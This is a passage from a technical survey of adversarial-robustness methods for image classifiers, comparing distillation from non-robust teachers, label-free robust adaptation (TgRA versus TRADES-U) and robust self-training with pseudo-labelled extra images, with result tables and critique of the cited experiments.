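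| Method | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65% | 60.65% | 79.82% | 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% | 58.80% | 80.85% | 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% | 59.64% | 77.85% | 45.80% |

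Robust accuracy rose with all five methods on the larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and fell with all five on the smaller one, ResNet-18. LTD lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy on the larger network and RSLAD gained 3.0 on the smaller one, although Zhou and Pei write that both kinds of accuracy rose on WideResNet-34-10 and fell on ResNet-18.

The teacher's size most likely changed along with the student's. Zhou and Pei describe the teachers as having different capacities, and they label each half of the table with one architecture without naming the teachers separately, which suggests that the teacher and student shared that architecture. If so, we cannot tell from this experiment alone whether the student's size or the teacher's made the difference.

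Other experiments partly fill this gap. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, again with poor results. Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 student with a ResNet-18 teacher and got good results, although that teacher trained jointly with the student. Results were better with the larger student, which supports Zhou and Pei's explanation. That explanation also means that a teacher no larger than the student can still be too hard to copy, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding on capacity.

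The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a later table from Zhou and Pei, the same ResNet-18 baseline drops from 51.71% accuracy under their standard PGD to 47.59% under 100-step PGD and 43.77% under AutoAttack. The methods with soft labels lose different amounts, so the differences in the capacity experiment could shrink or even reverse under AutoAttack. In the same table, LBGAT on ResNet-18 scores 49.57% under PGD, nearly four points more than in the capacity experiment, with no explanation for the change. LBGAT's clean accuracy of 88.70% on WideResNet-34-10 is also identical to the figure that Cui and colleagues report for a network twice as wide as their usual one.

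LTD should be compared with TRADES rather than ordinary adversarial training, because it includes the TRADES consistency term. On ResNet-18, TRADES reaches 53.84% accuracy under the same PGD attack. Replacing its hard labels with a standard teacher's soft labels therefore lowered accuracy under attack by about three points, rather than the one-point drop relative to ordinary adversarial training.

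### Starting the student as a copy of the teacher

CKTAT is Zhou and Pei's attempt to make a standard teacher's labels easier for a small student to learn. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\tau(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term matches the student's output on the attacked image to the teacher's softened output on the clean one. As in LTD, the temperature divides only the teacher's logits. The second term is the consistency term from TRADES. The student starts with the teacher's weights, so it can already recognise the classes, and training can focus on making that recognition robust. Copying the weights requires the two networks to have the same architecture.

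Zhou and Pei removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The full method uses τ = 5 and β = 6, and its clean accuracy and baselines match the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10.

| Version of CKTAT | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.45% | 56.80% |
| Student starts from random weights | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| No teacher term | 82.20% | 55.34% |
| No consistency term (β = 0) | 86.54% | 54.23% |
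| τ = 1 | 81.64% | 53.40% |

A separate table of temperatures gives 56.81% for the full method. The teacher term adds about 1.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.3 of clean accuracy. Zhou and Pei don't specify which labels the student used after they removed this term. It presumably used hard labels, because a network could minimise the remaining consistency term alone by giving the same output for every image. In that case, the third row is TRADES with a better starting point.

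The temperature matters more than the presence of a teacher. Robust accuracy rises from 53.40% at τ = 1 to 54.71% at τ = 3 and peaks at τ = 5. The unsoftened labels at τ = 1 lower robust accuracy by nearly two points compared with training without the teacher term. This supports the earlier suspicion that Zi and colleagues' natural soft labels, also at temperature 1, failed because they were too sharp.

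The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are the strongest evidence for CKTAT:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.92% | 43.77% |
| TRADES | 82.40% | 48.72% |
| LBGAT | 78.93% | 42.68% |
| LTD, starting from a standard model | 81.20% | 50.56% |
| CKTAT, β = 0 | 86.54% | 50.01% |
| CKTAT, β = 6 | 83.45% | 51.87% |

CKTAT beats TRADES by 3.2 points of robust accuracy and is slightly more accurate on clean images. The version with β = 0 tests a non-robust teacher more directly, since its only training target is the teacher's softened output. It gains 6.2 points of robust accuracy and 2.6 points of clean accuracy over hard labels. When LTD starts from a standard model, its accuracy under PGD rises from 50.80% in the capacity experiment to 54.34%, which moves it from below the hard-label baseline to above it.

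With a standard teacher the same size as the student, CKTAT does about as well as the ResNet-18 that Zi and colleagues trained on robust soft labels (51.49% under AutoAttack). This shows that a non-robust teacher can compete when the student uses it well, but it doesn't prove that robust and non-robust teachers are equally good, because the two papers use different training settings and neither reports the variation across repeated runs.

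It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from what the teacher has learned. In Zi and colleagues' comparison, label smoothing, which uses no teacher, raised AutoAttack accuracy by about three points over hard labels, roughly as much as CKTAT gains over TRADES. Softer labels may help for the same reason whether they come from a trained network or a fixed formula. A fair control would smooth the hard labels until they were as soft as the teacher's at τ = 5, but neither Chen and Lee's temperature experiment nor Zhou and Pei's ablations include one.

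### The multi-view explanation

The three papers explain the benefit of a standard teacher differently. Chen and Lee attribute it to labels that describe ambiguous images better. Cui and colleagues suggest that a standard teacher more accurately represents which classes resemble each other, so a student that learns from it may mistake a dog for a cat but is less likely to mistake a dog for a truck. Zhou and Pei argue that a standard network learns features that an adversarially trained one never learns.

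Their argument uses Allen-Zhu and Li's hypothesis that each class has several features, any one of which is enough to recognise it. In the simplest version, each class has two features. Sixty percent of its images show both (multi-view images), and the rest show only one (single-view images), with 20 percent for each feature. A network first learns one feature, which is enough to classify 80 percent of the images. In ordinary training, learning the other feature always reduces the error, because the network can then classify the remaining 20 percent.

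In adversarial training, learning a second feature of a class may not help with images that show both features. Learning it adds evidence for the correct class, but the weights for a newly learned feature also respond weakly to many other features, and an attacker can exploit these responses until further training removes them.

Zhou and Pei's formula is easier to follow in simplified notation. Suppose each feature adds 1 to the correct logit. An attack through the first feature adds a to a wrong logit, and an attack through the second adds b. Let μ be the share of single-view images, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), which turns a lead of z in logits into a probability. Learning the second feature doesn't pay if

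$$(1-\mu)\big[\sigma(1-a)-\sigma(2-a-b)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\sigma(1-b).$$

The left side is the loss on images with both features, and the right side is the gain on images with only the second.

Zhou and Pei choose values equivalent to μ = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 2.4. The loss is then about 0.187 and the gain about 0.040, so the student has no incentive to learn the second feature. (They write 2.9 in one exponent where their own values give 3.3, but the conclusion is the same with either number.)

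The conclusion depends heavily on b, which Zhou and Pei assume rather than measure. At b = 1.5, the loss and gain are almost equal, and at any lower value the student benefits overall from learning the second feature. If b is below 1, learning it helps even on images that show both features, because the feature then contributes more than the attack through it. They justify a high value by arguing that the student has only begun to learn the feature, so its weights are still easy to attack. That is plausible early in training, but the conclusion holds only if b stays high long enough that the student never learns the feature. The formula also adds a and b in full, as though the attacker could use the whole perturbation budget on each feature at once. If the two attacks have to share the budget, the loss is smaller.

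The argument also depends on the standard teacher having learned both features. Zhou and Pei derive this from the assumption that a network can classify an image only through its features. Real networks can also memorise training images, and a teacher that memorised the last 20 percent would not have learned the second feature and could not pass it on to the student.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the multi-view account does not predict the result of the capacity experiment, because it does not include network size. Zhou and Pei explain the failures on ResNet-18 with a second factor, the difficulty of learning the labels. Together, the two factors can explain almost any result after the fact, because any improvement can be attributed to good guidance and any decline to labels that are too hard to learn. The improvement in clean accuracy is consistent with their account, but also with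 the other two explanations. In their visualisations, the network trained with CKTAT picks up more distinguishing features than the one trained with TRADES, but the visualisations do not identify the cause.

### Pairing a standard teacher with a robust one

Some methods use a standard teacher only for what it does well and leave the attacked images to a robust teacher. In Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD), the student matches a standard teacher on clean images and an adversarially trained one on attacked images. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CIARD*, add two things to this arrangement. The first is a term that pushes the student away from the standard teacher's mistakes:

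$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'),r(x')\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Push}\big(p(x'),q(x')\big).$$

Here r is the robust teacher's output. The push term is the KL divergence between the student and the standard teacher, measured only on attacked images that the standard teacher gets wrong. Because of the minus sign, training increases this divergence. The second addition is to keep training the robust teacher on the current attacked images after the first 50 of 300 epochs.

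For CIFAR-10, the standard teacher is a ResNet-56 with a clean accuracy of 93.18% and a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. The robust teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 that trained with TRADES. Lu and colleagues give these AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 student, where B-MTARD is a later version of MTARD that balances the two teachers during training:

| Method | Teachers | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
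|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.99% | 50.98% |
| MTARD | Standard and robust | 87.36% | 46.18% |
| B-MTARD | Standard and robust | 88.20% | 47.44% |
| CIARD | Standard and robust | 88.87% | 48.88% |

The students with two teachers are more accurate on clean images but less robust than the student with only a robust teacher. CIARD's clean accuracy is 4.9 points higher than RSLAD's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.1 points lower. With a MobileNetV2 student, the differences are 5.7 and 3.9 points.

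CIARD's ablation measures only part of what the standard teacher contributes. With neither the push term nor a retrained robust teacher, the student scores 87.76% on clean images and 53.84% under PGD. Retraining the robust teacher raises these scores to 88.63% and 54.03%. Adding the push term, which uses the standard teacher as an example of what to avoid, raises them to 88.86% and 54.54%, a gain of about half a point in robust accuracy. Every version in the ablation uses the standard teacher to label the clean images, so the effect of those labels isn't measured.

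*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a method in which a robust teacher labels both clean and attacked images and the student also matches the teacher's features. It then tests the effect of having a standard teacher label the clean images instead. Both teachers were WideResNet-34-10s, and the student was a variant of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the change raised clean accuracy slightly, from 83.25% to 84.08%, but did not improve robustness, with AutoAttack accuracy going from 51.81% to 51.69%. The effect may have been so small because the labels for clean images had only a tenth of the weight in the loss.

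Takahashi and colleagues also varied the size of the student, using the best training settings for each method. Adding the standard teacher did not improve the clean accuracy of a student with 1 million parameters. It added about half a point at 5 million and 11 million parameters, and about one point at 21 million, from 83.93% to 84.97%. It changed AutoAttack accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points at every size. Training with this second teacher took about one and a half times as long, not counting the training needed to make the first teacher robust.

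## Making a deployed model robust without labels

All the methods so far rely on a labelled training set. Someone who downloads a pretrained model and runs it on a new kind of image may have neither labels for those images nor the model's original training data. Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled images it receives in use. This can recover lost accuracy, but it doesn't protect against attacks. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation without Source Data* (Agarwal, Paudel and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method on photographs of office objects, and the adapted model had 87.6% clean accuracy but 0.0% under PGD-20 at a budget of 4/255.

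Bianchettin and colleagues asked whether a deployed model can teach a robust copy of itself. In their method, Teacher-guided Robust Adaptation (TgRA), the teacher and student start from the same non-robust weights. The student then trains for 30 epochs on stored unlabelled images, perturbed by 5-step PGD attacks against the student, while the teacher receives only the original images.

### Two losses that differ in one term

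The main baseline is TRADES-U, an unlabelled version of TRADES. It is close to LTD, but LTD needs true labels to generate its attacks. With q for the teacher's output and p for the student's, the TRADES-U loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

and the TgRA loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

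TRADES-U and TgRA differ only in the second term, where TRADES-U compares the student's output under attack with the student's own clean output and TgRA compares it with the teacher's.

The TgRA loss is the same as the earlier RSLAD loss except for the weighting and the order of the two outputs inside the divergence. The RSLAD loss gave poor results when Zi and colleagues used it with a standard teacher and a smaller student.

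The two losses also have the same ideal solution. Each is zero only when the student gives the teacher's clean output on the clean image and on every image within the budget. Training can approach that solution differently under each loss, and the losses can lead to different compromises when the student can't reach it.

### The moving reference

Bianchettin and colleagues argue that TgRA trains more stably because its reference does not depend on the student. Their argument compares the gradients of the two second terms. For TRADES-U, the student's weights affect both outputs in the divergence, so the gradient has two parts. Written in terms of logits, it is

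$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=J(x)^\top a+J(x')^\top b,$$

where J contains the derivatives of the student's logits with respect to its weights, and

$$a_i=p_i(x)\Big[\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x')}-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],\qquad b_i=p_i(x')-p_i(x).$$

The term with b pulls the attacked output towards the clean one, as intended, but the term with a pulls the clean output towards the attacked one. In TgRA, the term with a disappears because the student's weights don't affect q(x), and b becomes $p_i(x')-q_i(x)$.

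Suppose a two-class student outputs (0.95, 0.05) on a clean image, and an attack changes this to (0.05, 0.95). For the correct class, b is −0.90 and a is 0.28. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit on the attacked image but lowers it about a third as strongly on the clean one.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so the first term of the loss and its gradient are both zero. Nothing yet opposes the pull on the clean output, which has a strength of 1.68 at β = 6. If the clean output falls to (0.80, 0.20) while the attacked output stays the same, the pull grows to about 4.2, and the first term opposes it with a strength of only 0.15. Raising β strengthens both the harmful and useful parts of the gradient, so TRADES-U should be more sensitive to β than TgRA.

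The decomposition is correct if PGD finds the worst attack, but it doesn't show that the extra part dominates. The clean and attacked images pass through the same weights, so a change that raises the correct logit on one will often raise it on the other. If every weight affected both logits equally, the two forces in the example would combine to −0.62, and the correct logit would still rise. Bianchettin and colleagues don't prove that either method converges, and they don't bound the student's final robustness.

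The training curves are consistent with the argument but don't test it well. Clean accuracy drops early under TRADES-U and recovers slowly. On ImageNet, it also drops early under TgRA, because a fixed target doesn't stop the student's clean output from changing, but it recovers within a few epochs.

A more direct test would keep the student's clean output as the reference but block the gradient through it. This removes the extra gradient, although the reference still changes from one update to the next. Bianchettin and colleagues didn't run this control, so their results can't show how much of the harm comes from the extra gradient and how much from the changing reference.

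Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, did block this gradient, and they compared the result with using fixed labels from a standard classifier. Their students also trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Fixed labels gave clearly better robustness with many unlabelled images, up to 32,000, but about the same with few. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two methods performed similarly. Combining them worked better than either alone. A moving reference is therefore not always harmful, at least when the student also trains on some true labels.

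Without labels, drift can be severe over long runs. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed teacher with one whose weights were a running average of the student's. On one pass through a corrupted version of ImageNet, the students' accuracy averaged 28.8% with the fixed teacher and 27.3% with the moving one. Over 20 repetitions, the averages were 31.3% and 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for the model without adaptation. In another test, a teacher that moved very slowly did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100. These experiments included no attacks, so they support the account of drift but not any claim about adversarial robustness.

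### CIFAR-10 with plentiful and scarce images

For CIFAR-10, both networks start as a WideResNet-34 trained normally on the training set. Bianchettin and colleagues simulate a new environment by adding noise, blur and colour changes at severity 1 or 2 (0 means no change), and they test at the same severity. "Clean" in these tables means unattacked, so a clean image may still be corrupted. The attack budget is 8/255.

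| Adaptation images | Severity | β | TgRA, clean | TgRA, PGD-20 | TRADES-U, clean | TRADES-U, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0 | 6 | 88.22% | 46.39% | 79.06% | 45.50% |
| Training set | 0 | 12 | 87.89% | 47.47% | 66.65% | 39.32% |
| Training set | 2 | 6 | 64.19% | 33.18% | 56.64% | 26.74% |
| Half of test set | 0 | 6 | 73.46% | 28.54% | 66.42% | 13.70% |
| Half of test set | 0 | 12 | 74.20% | 32.24% | 47.72% | 16.10% |
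| Half of test set | 2 | 6 | 42.70% | 16.30% | 31.96% | 2.70% |

With the full training set and no corruption, TgRA's advantage at β = 6 is almost entirely in clean accuracy. Doubling β hardly affects TgRA but lowers TRADES-U's clean accuracy by 12 points and its robust accuracy by 6, as expected from the gradient argument. The comparison may still be unfair to TRADES-U, because both of its scores fall as β rises from 6. A value below 6 might have improved both, but Bianchettin and colleagues didn't test one on CIFAR-10.

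The experiments with the training set are also a weak test of adaptation without labels. The model has already learned these images with their labels, so it probably classifies the uncorrupted versions correctly almost every time. Withholding the labels therefore removes very little information.

Adapting on half of the test set and evaluating on the other half avoids this problem, because the model has never trained on those images. TgRA's robust accuracy at β = 6 falls by nearly 18 points, and TRADES-U's falls by nearly 32. The adaptation set also shrinks from 50,000 images to 5,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer images from the effect of using unfamiliar ones.

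TgRA beats TRADES-U most clearly here, but the adapted model is not obviously better than the original. A similar standard network of Chen and Lee's had at least 94.5% clean accuracy. If the original model here started near that level, the student lost about 20 points of accuracy on ordinary images in exchange for resisting attacks on 28.54% of them.

Robust accuracy is also low in absolute terms when images are plentiful. Uesato and colleagues list the original TRADES network, also a WideResNet-34, at 84.92% clean accuracy and 57.11% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, the latter over ten points higher than TgRA's. The short fine-tuning schedule is a more likely cause than the missing labels, since fine-tuning the same pretrained model using TRADES with labels reaches only 45.68%. TgRA also leaves the teacher's outputs at temperature 1, whereas Zhou and Pei, whose student also started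 as a copy of a standard teacher, got their best results at a temperature of 5.

Bianchettin and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models with PGD-20, another gradient-based attack called PGN, and Square Attack. They did not run the full AutoAttack suite, which includes Square Attack. The student trained with TgRA at β = 6 on the full training set kept 54.77% accuracy under PGN and 53.18% under Square Attack, and PGD lowered its accuracy more than either. TRADES-U at β = 12 was slightly less accurate under Square Attack (38.52%) than under PGD (39.32%), a mild sign of gradient masking. Other networks have scored three to eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so a 0.9-point lead under PGD could easily disappear under AutoAttack, though a 15-point lead probably would not.

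### ImageNet, including a setting where TgRA loses

The ImageNet experiments use half of the validation set for adaptation and half for testing. The networks are a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), and PGD is the only attack.

| Network and budget | Severity | β | TgRA, clean | TgRA, PGD | TRADES-U, clean | TRADES-U, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 0 | 6 | 71.92% | 39.34% | 67.03% | 40.08% |
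| ViT-B/16, 2/255 | 2 | 6 | 64.90% | 32.00% | 58.03% | 30.26% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 0 | 2 | 67.94% | 30.86% | 68.64% | 25.38% |
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 0 | 6 | 64.13% | 33.88% | 64.03% | 29.60% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 0 | 6 | 56.13% | 16.30% | 57.71% | 13.03% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 2 | 2 | 56.33% | 3.96% | 55.35% | 7.17% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 2 | 4 | 50.50% | 10.48% | 51.85% | 8.78% |

The ResNet-50 results at 2/255 are the best evidence for TgRA, because the two methods have nearly the same clean accuracy and TgRA is four to five points more robust. These results also include a low β, which the CIFAR-10 comparison lacks. On the uncorrupted images, the ViT-B/16 student gains 4.9 points of clean accuracy from TgRA but loses 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

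TgRA does clearly worse with the ResNet-50 at 4/255, severity 2 and β = 2, where its student has almost no robustness. One plausible reason is that with such a small weight, the student can match the teacher on clean images while learning little from the attacked ones. Raising β to 4 gives TgRA the more robust student but lowers clean accuracy by nearly six points. At β = 12, clean accuracy is down to 42.20%. TgRA is therefore sensitive to β in this setting, although it wasn't on CIFAR-10.

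More unlabelled images generally helped on ImageNet too. Bianchettin and colleagues increased the share of the validation set used for adaptation from 50% to 80%, with no corruption, and tested on another 10%. TgRA's robust accuracy with the ResNet-50 rose from 35.34% to 38.22% at 2/255 and from 16.84% to 20.70% at 4/255. When they used 90% for adaptation, robust accuracy at 2/255 fell to 34.56%. The paper doesn't report the variation across repeated runs, so this drop may be noise.

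### Comparison with fine-tuning on labels

Bianchettin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models with true labels. Their supervised baselines include two variants of TRADES. MART treats misclassified images differently, and DKL changes the form of the KL term. These are the results without corruption, using the ResNet-50 at 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 training set, clean | PGD | Half of CIFAR-10 test set, clean | PGD | ImageNet, clean | PGD |
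|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.83% | 43.76% | 70.52% | 16.84% | 63.13% | 25.89% |
| TRADES | 79.22% | 45.68% | 60.28% | 11.58% | 55.76% | 27.87% |
| MART | 93.91% | 25.08% | 89.00% | 9.48% | 52.21% | 28.81% |
| DKL | 76.73% | 40.69% | 66.14% | 25.54% | 67.15% | 23.88% |
| TgRA, no labels | 88.22% | 46.39% | 74.38% | 32.28% | 64.13% | 33.88% |

TgRA has the highest robust accuracy in all three settings without using labels. But its figures on half of the test set match the earlier results at β = 12, while TRADES and MART used β = 6. At β = 6, TgRA's robust accuracy is 28.54%, still three points above DKL's. At severity 2, TgRA leads DKL by only 0.1 points in robust accuracy (16.30% versus 16.20%) and has lower clean accuracy (42.70% versus 50.76%).

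Ordinary adversarial training also beats TgRA on the CIFAR-10 training set at severity 2, by 66.51% to 62.10% on clean images and by 32.23% to 31.45% under PGD. The main results list TgRA at 64.19% and 33.18% for what appears to be the same setting, which would put TgRA ahead under PGD. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so gaps of one or two points between these methods are weak evidence that one is better.

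This comparison does not show that labels are useless. A label for one of the 5,000 test images gives only its class, while the teacher's soft output also reflects what the model learned from 50,000 other images. The supervised baselines overfit the small set, and the soft outputs may have reduced overfitting. Training on both true labels and the teacher's outputs would show what the labels add, but no method in the comparison did this.

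### The teacher's accuracy on the new images

TgRA's teacher is not completely fixed, because Bianchettin and colleagues keep its batch-normalisation layers active so that it adjusts to the corrupted images. These layers rescale activations by their mean and variance, so the teacher's outputs can change during training. The gradient argument still holds, because no gradient passes through the teacher and the changes depend on the images, not on the student's mistakes. The fixed-weight teachers in Sójka and colleagues' experiments also recalculated the mean and variance for every batch and remained stable.

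It is unclear how much the adjustment contributes. Bianchettin and colleagues credit it with the student's rising clean accuracy on corrupted images but don't report results without it. An earlier workshop paper from February 2026, *Robust Domain Adaptation through Teacher-Guided Adversarial Training*, describes the teacher as frozen and gives a starting learning rate of 0.01, while the later paper gives 0.001. Yet the two papers report identical CIFAR-10 results. A standard ViT-B/16 has no batch-normalisation layers, so a teacher with that architecture presumably stayed fixed.

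In another experiment in the workshop paper, the teacher received the original images while the student trained on corrupted versions. At severity 2 and β = 6, the student reached 72.72% clean and 34.79% robust accuracy on corrupted test images, up from 64.19% and 33.18% when the teacher also received corrupted images. At severity 1, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but robust accuracy fell by more than two. Better teacher outputs thus improved accuracy more reliably than robustness. A deployed model would also rarely have access to the uncorrupted originals.

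Agarwal and colleagues found a larger benefit from accurate labels in a related setting. They first adapted a standard model to the new, unlabelled images, then used its predicted classes to train another network on attacked images. On PACS, which has seven classes drawn from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this network reached 84.6% accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255, compared with 66.5% for a network that learned from a robust model's predictions. However, the two networks started from different weights, and the one trained with the standard labeller began from an encoder already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The result therefore supports using a non-robust labeller, but doesn't show that robust models are unnecessary.

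Starting from a robust model adapted to the same task became more useful as the number of classes grew. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, this raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 58.0%, but on PACS, robust accuracy fell from 84.6% to 76.9%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a standard model mislabels more images when there are more classes, and that a student with no other source of robustness depends entirely on those labels.

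## Standard classifiers as labellers of extra training images

Agarwal and colleagues trained their student using only the class that a standard model assigned to each image. Researchers also use such hard labels to enlarge a labelled training set. A standard classifier labels extra images, and the student trains adversarially on the original and extra images together. This is the simplest use of a non-robust teacher, and on CIFAR-10 it has led to much higher robust accuracy than the soft-label methods described earlier.

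Extra images help because adversarial training badly overfits small training sets. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone peaked at 54.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, then fell to 45.29% by the end of training.

### Robust self-training

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their version robust self-training. It has three steps:

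1. Train a classifier normally on the labelled images.
2. Use its top class as the label for each unlabelled image (a pseudo-label).
3. Train a new network with TRADES on both sets of images.

The labeller was a WideResNet-28-10 trained normally on CIFAR-10, with 96.0% clean accuracy, and the student had the same architecture. The 500,000 extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10's images also came from. For each class, another standard network selected the 50,000 images that looked most like that class.

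The table compares this student with several controls at a budget of 8/255. Every network except the one in the first row is a WideResNet-28-10, and the attack is 40-step PGD with five restarts.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, stopped early | None | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, only the consistency term on extra images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
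| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training with pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training improved robust accuracy by 7.1 points over the published TRADES network and by 8.4 points over a network of the same size. The last row shows that the extra images and their labels provide no robustness without adversarial training.

Uesato and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method. Their students train on hard labels for the attacked images, and the best version adds a consistency term. The team also took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, keeping an image only if its search keyword matched a CIFAR-10 class and a standard network with 96.0% accuracy confirmed that class.

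In their results, the measured gain depended heavily on the attack. With 200,000 extra images, the accuracy of a 34-layer WideResNet rose from 57.11% to 62.18% under a 20-step attack, but only from 52.58% to 53.35% under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that tries each wrong class separately. A 106-layer network reached 56.30%, so the smaller one may have lacked the capacity to use the extra images.

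Carmon and colleagues' seven-point gain could also shrink under a stronger attack, but probably would not disappear. Under AutoAttack, one million generated images raised the best accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 from 54.37% to 63.35%.

### How much the labeller's mistakes matter

A classifier that is 95% accurate mislabels 50,000 of one million images, while one that is 99% accurate mislabels 10,000. Replacing the first with the second cuts the number of mistakes to one fifth but changes only about 4% of the training labels.

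Uesato and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes while holding the student's images fixed. The student had 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels. In one version, they replaced labels at random with wrong ones. In the other, they varied the labeller's training set from 500 to 20,000 images, which lowered its error rate from 48% to 7%.

Robust accuracy was almost the same whether 1% or 20% of the pseudo-labels were wrong when the mistakes were random, and it hardly changed between 7% and 23% when they were the labeller's own. Even with nearly half the labels wrong, the student was more robust than the best baseline without the extra images, by 8.0 points with random mistakes and 6.3 with the labeller's own. Whether a labeller is 95% or 99% accurate should therefore matter little, at least for robustness. However, the experiment used only the 20-step attack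 and far fewer images than the main results.

Random labelling mistakes are probably less harmful than systematic ones because they don't favour any one wrong class. If half the labels for cat images are wrong at random, each of the nine other classes gets only about 5.6% of the cat images, and "cat" is still by far their most common label. A real labeller tends to repeat its mistakes, such as calling certain cats dogs, and the student can learn them.

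Carmon and colleagues varied the labeller similarly on a larger scale, training it on 2,000 to 32,000 labelled images and keeping the student's total at 550,000 images. With 8,000 labels, the student matched the robust accuracy of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000, its robust accuracy was only about two points lower, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the labeller's. However, the network that selected the extra images had been trained on all 50,000 labels, so the whole procedure needs somewhat more labels than these counts.

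Uesato and colleagues explain this tolerance by dividing the robust error into the same two parts as TRADES. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has about 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. Mistakes on clean images account for about 13 points of its robust error, and changes in its predictions under attack account for the other 41. To reduce the larger part, a student must learn to keep its predictions stable around each image, and it can learn this even from an image with the wrong label.

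A simplified model of the data shows how mistakes can average out. Both papers use a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, in which each image is $x_i = y_i\mu + \varepsilon_i$, where μ is a fixed pattern and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The student is a linear classifier whose weights are the average of the images multiplied by their pseudo-labels $\tilde y_i$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu+\frac1n\sum_i\tilde y_i\varepsilon_i.$$

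If the labeller has accuracy a, the factor in front of μ is about 2a − 1. Mistakes weaken the useful pattern without changing its direction, and the noise mostly averages out as n grows. The factor is 0.90 for a 95% accurate labeller and 0.98 for a 99% accurate one. Ignoring a small bias in the noise, the less accurate labeller can make up the difference with (0.98/0.90)², or about 1.19, times as many images. Carmon and colleagues prove that a labeller with an error rate of up to one third is good enough in this model, given enough unlabelled images. Real networks and images are much more complicated, so the figure of 1.19 is only an illustration.

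Images that belong to none of the classes are a separate problem, because no label for them can be right. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of their extra images, or 25,000 to 50,000, were irrelevant. If the labeller was 96% accurate on the rest, it mislabelled about 18,000 to 19,000 relevant images. In a test with a smaller network, a set of entirely irrelevant images gave almost no benefit, while a set with 80% relevant images was nearly as good as the original. Uesato and colleagues blame irrelevant images for a drop in accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack, from 53.35% to 48.99%, when they increased their own set from 200,000 to 500,000 images.

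### What the labeller contributes

The labellers in both papers were trained only on CIFAR-10's labelled images, so they could not pass on information from outside that dataset. The new information came from the extra images, which the labellers made usable for training by assigning them labels.

Experiments with true labels suggest that a better labeller could add little. SVHN has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues replaced the extra images' labels with a standard network's predictions, 1.6% of which were wrong. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled images and added 32,000 others. Robust accuracy was 32.5% without the added images, 54.1% for the best student with pseudo-labels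 and 55.5% with true labels.

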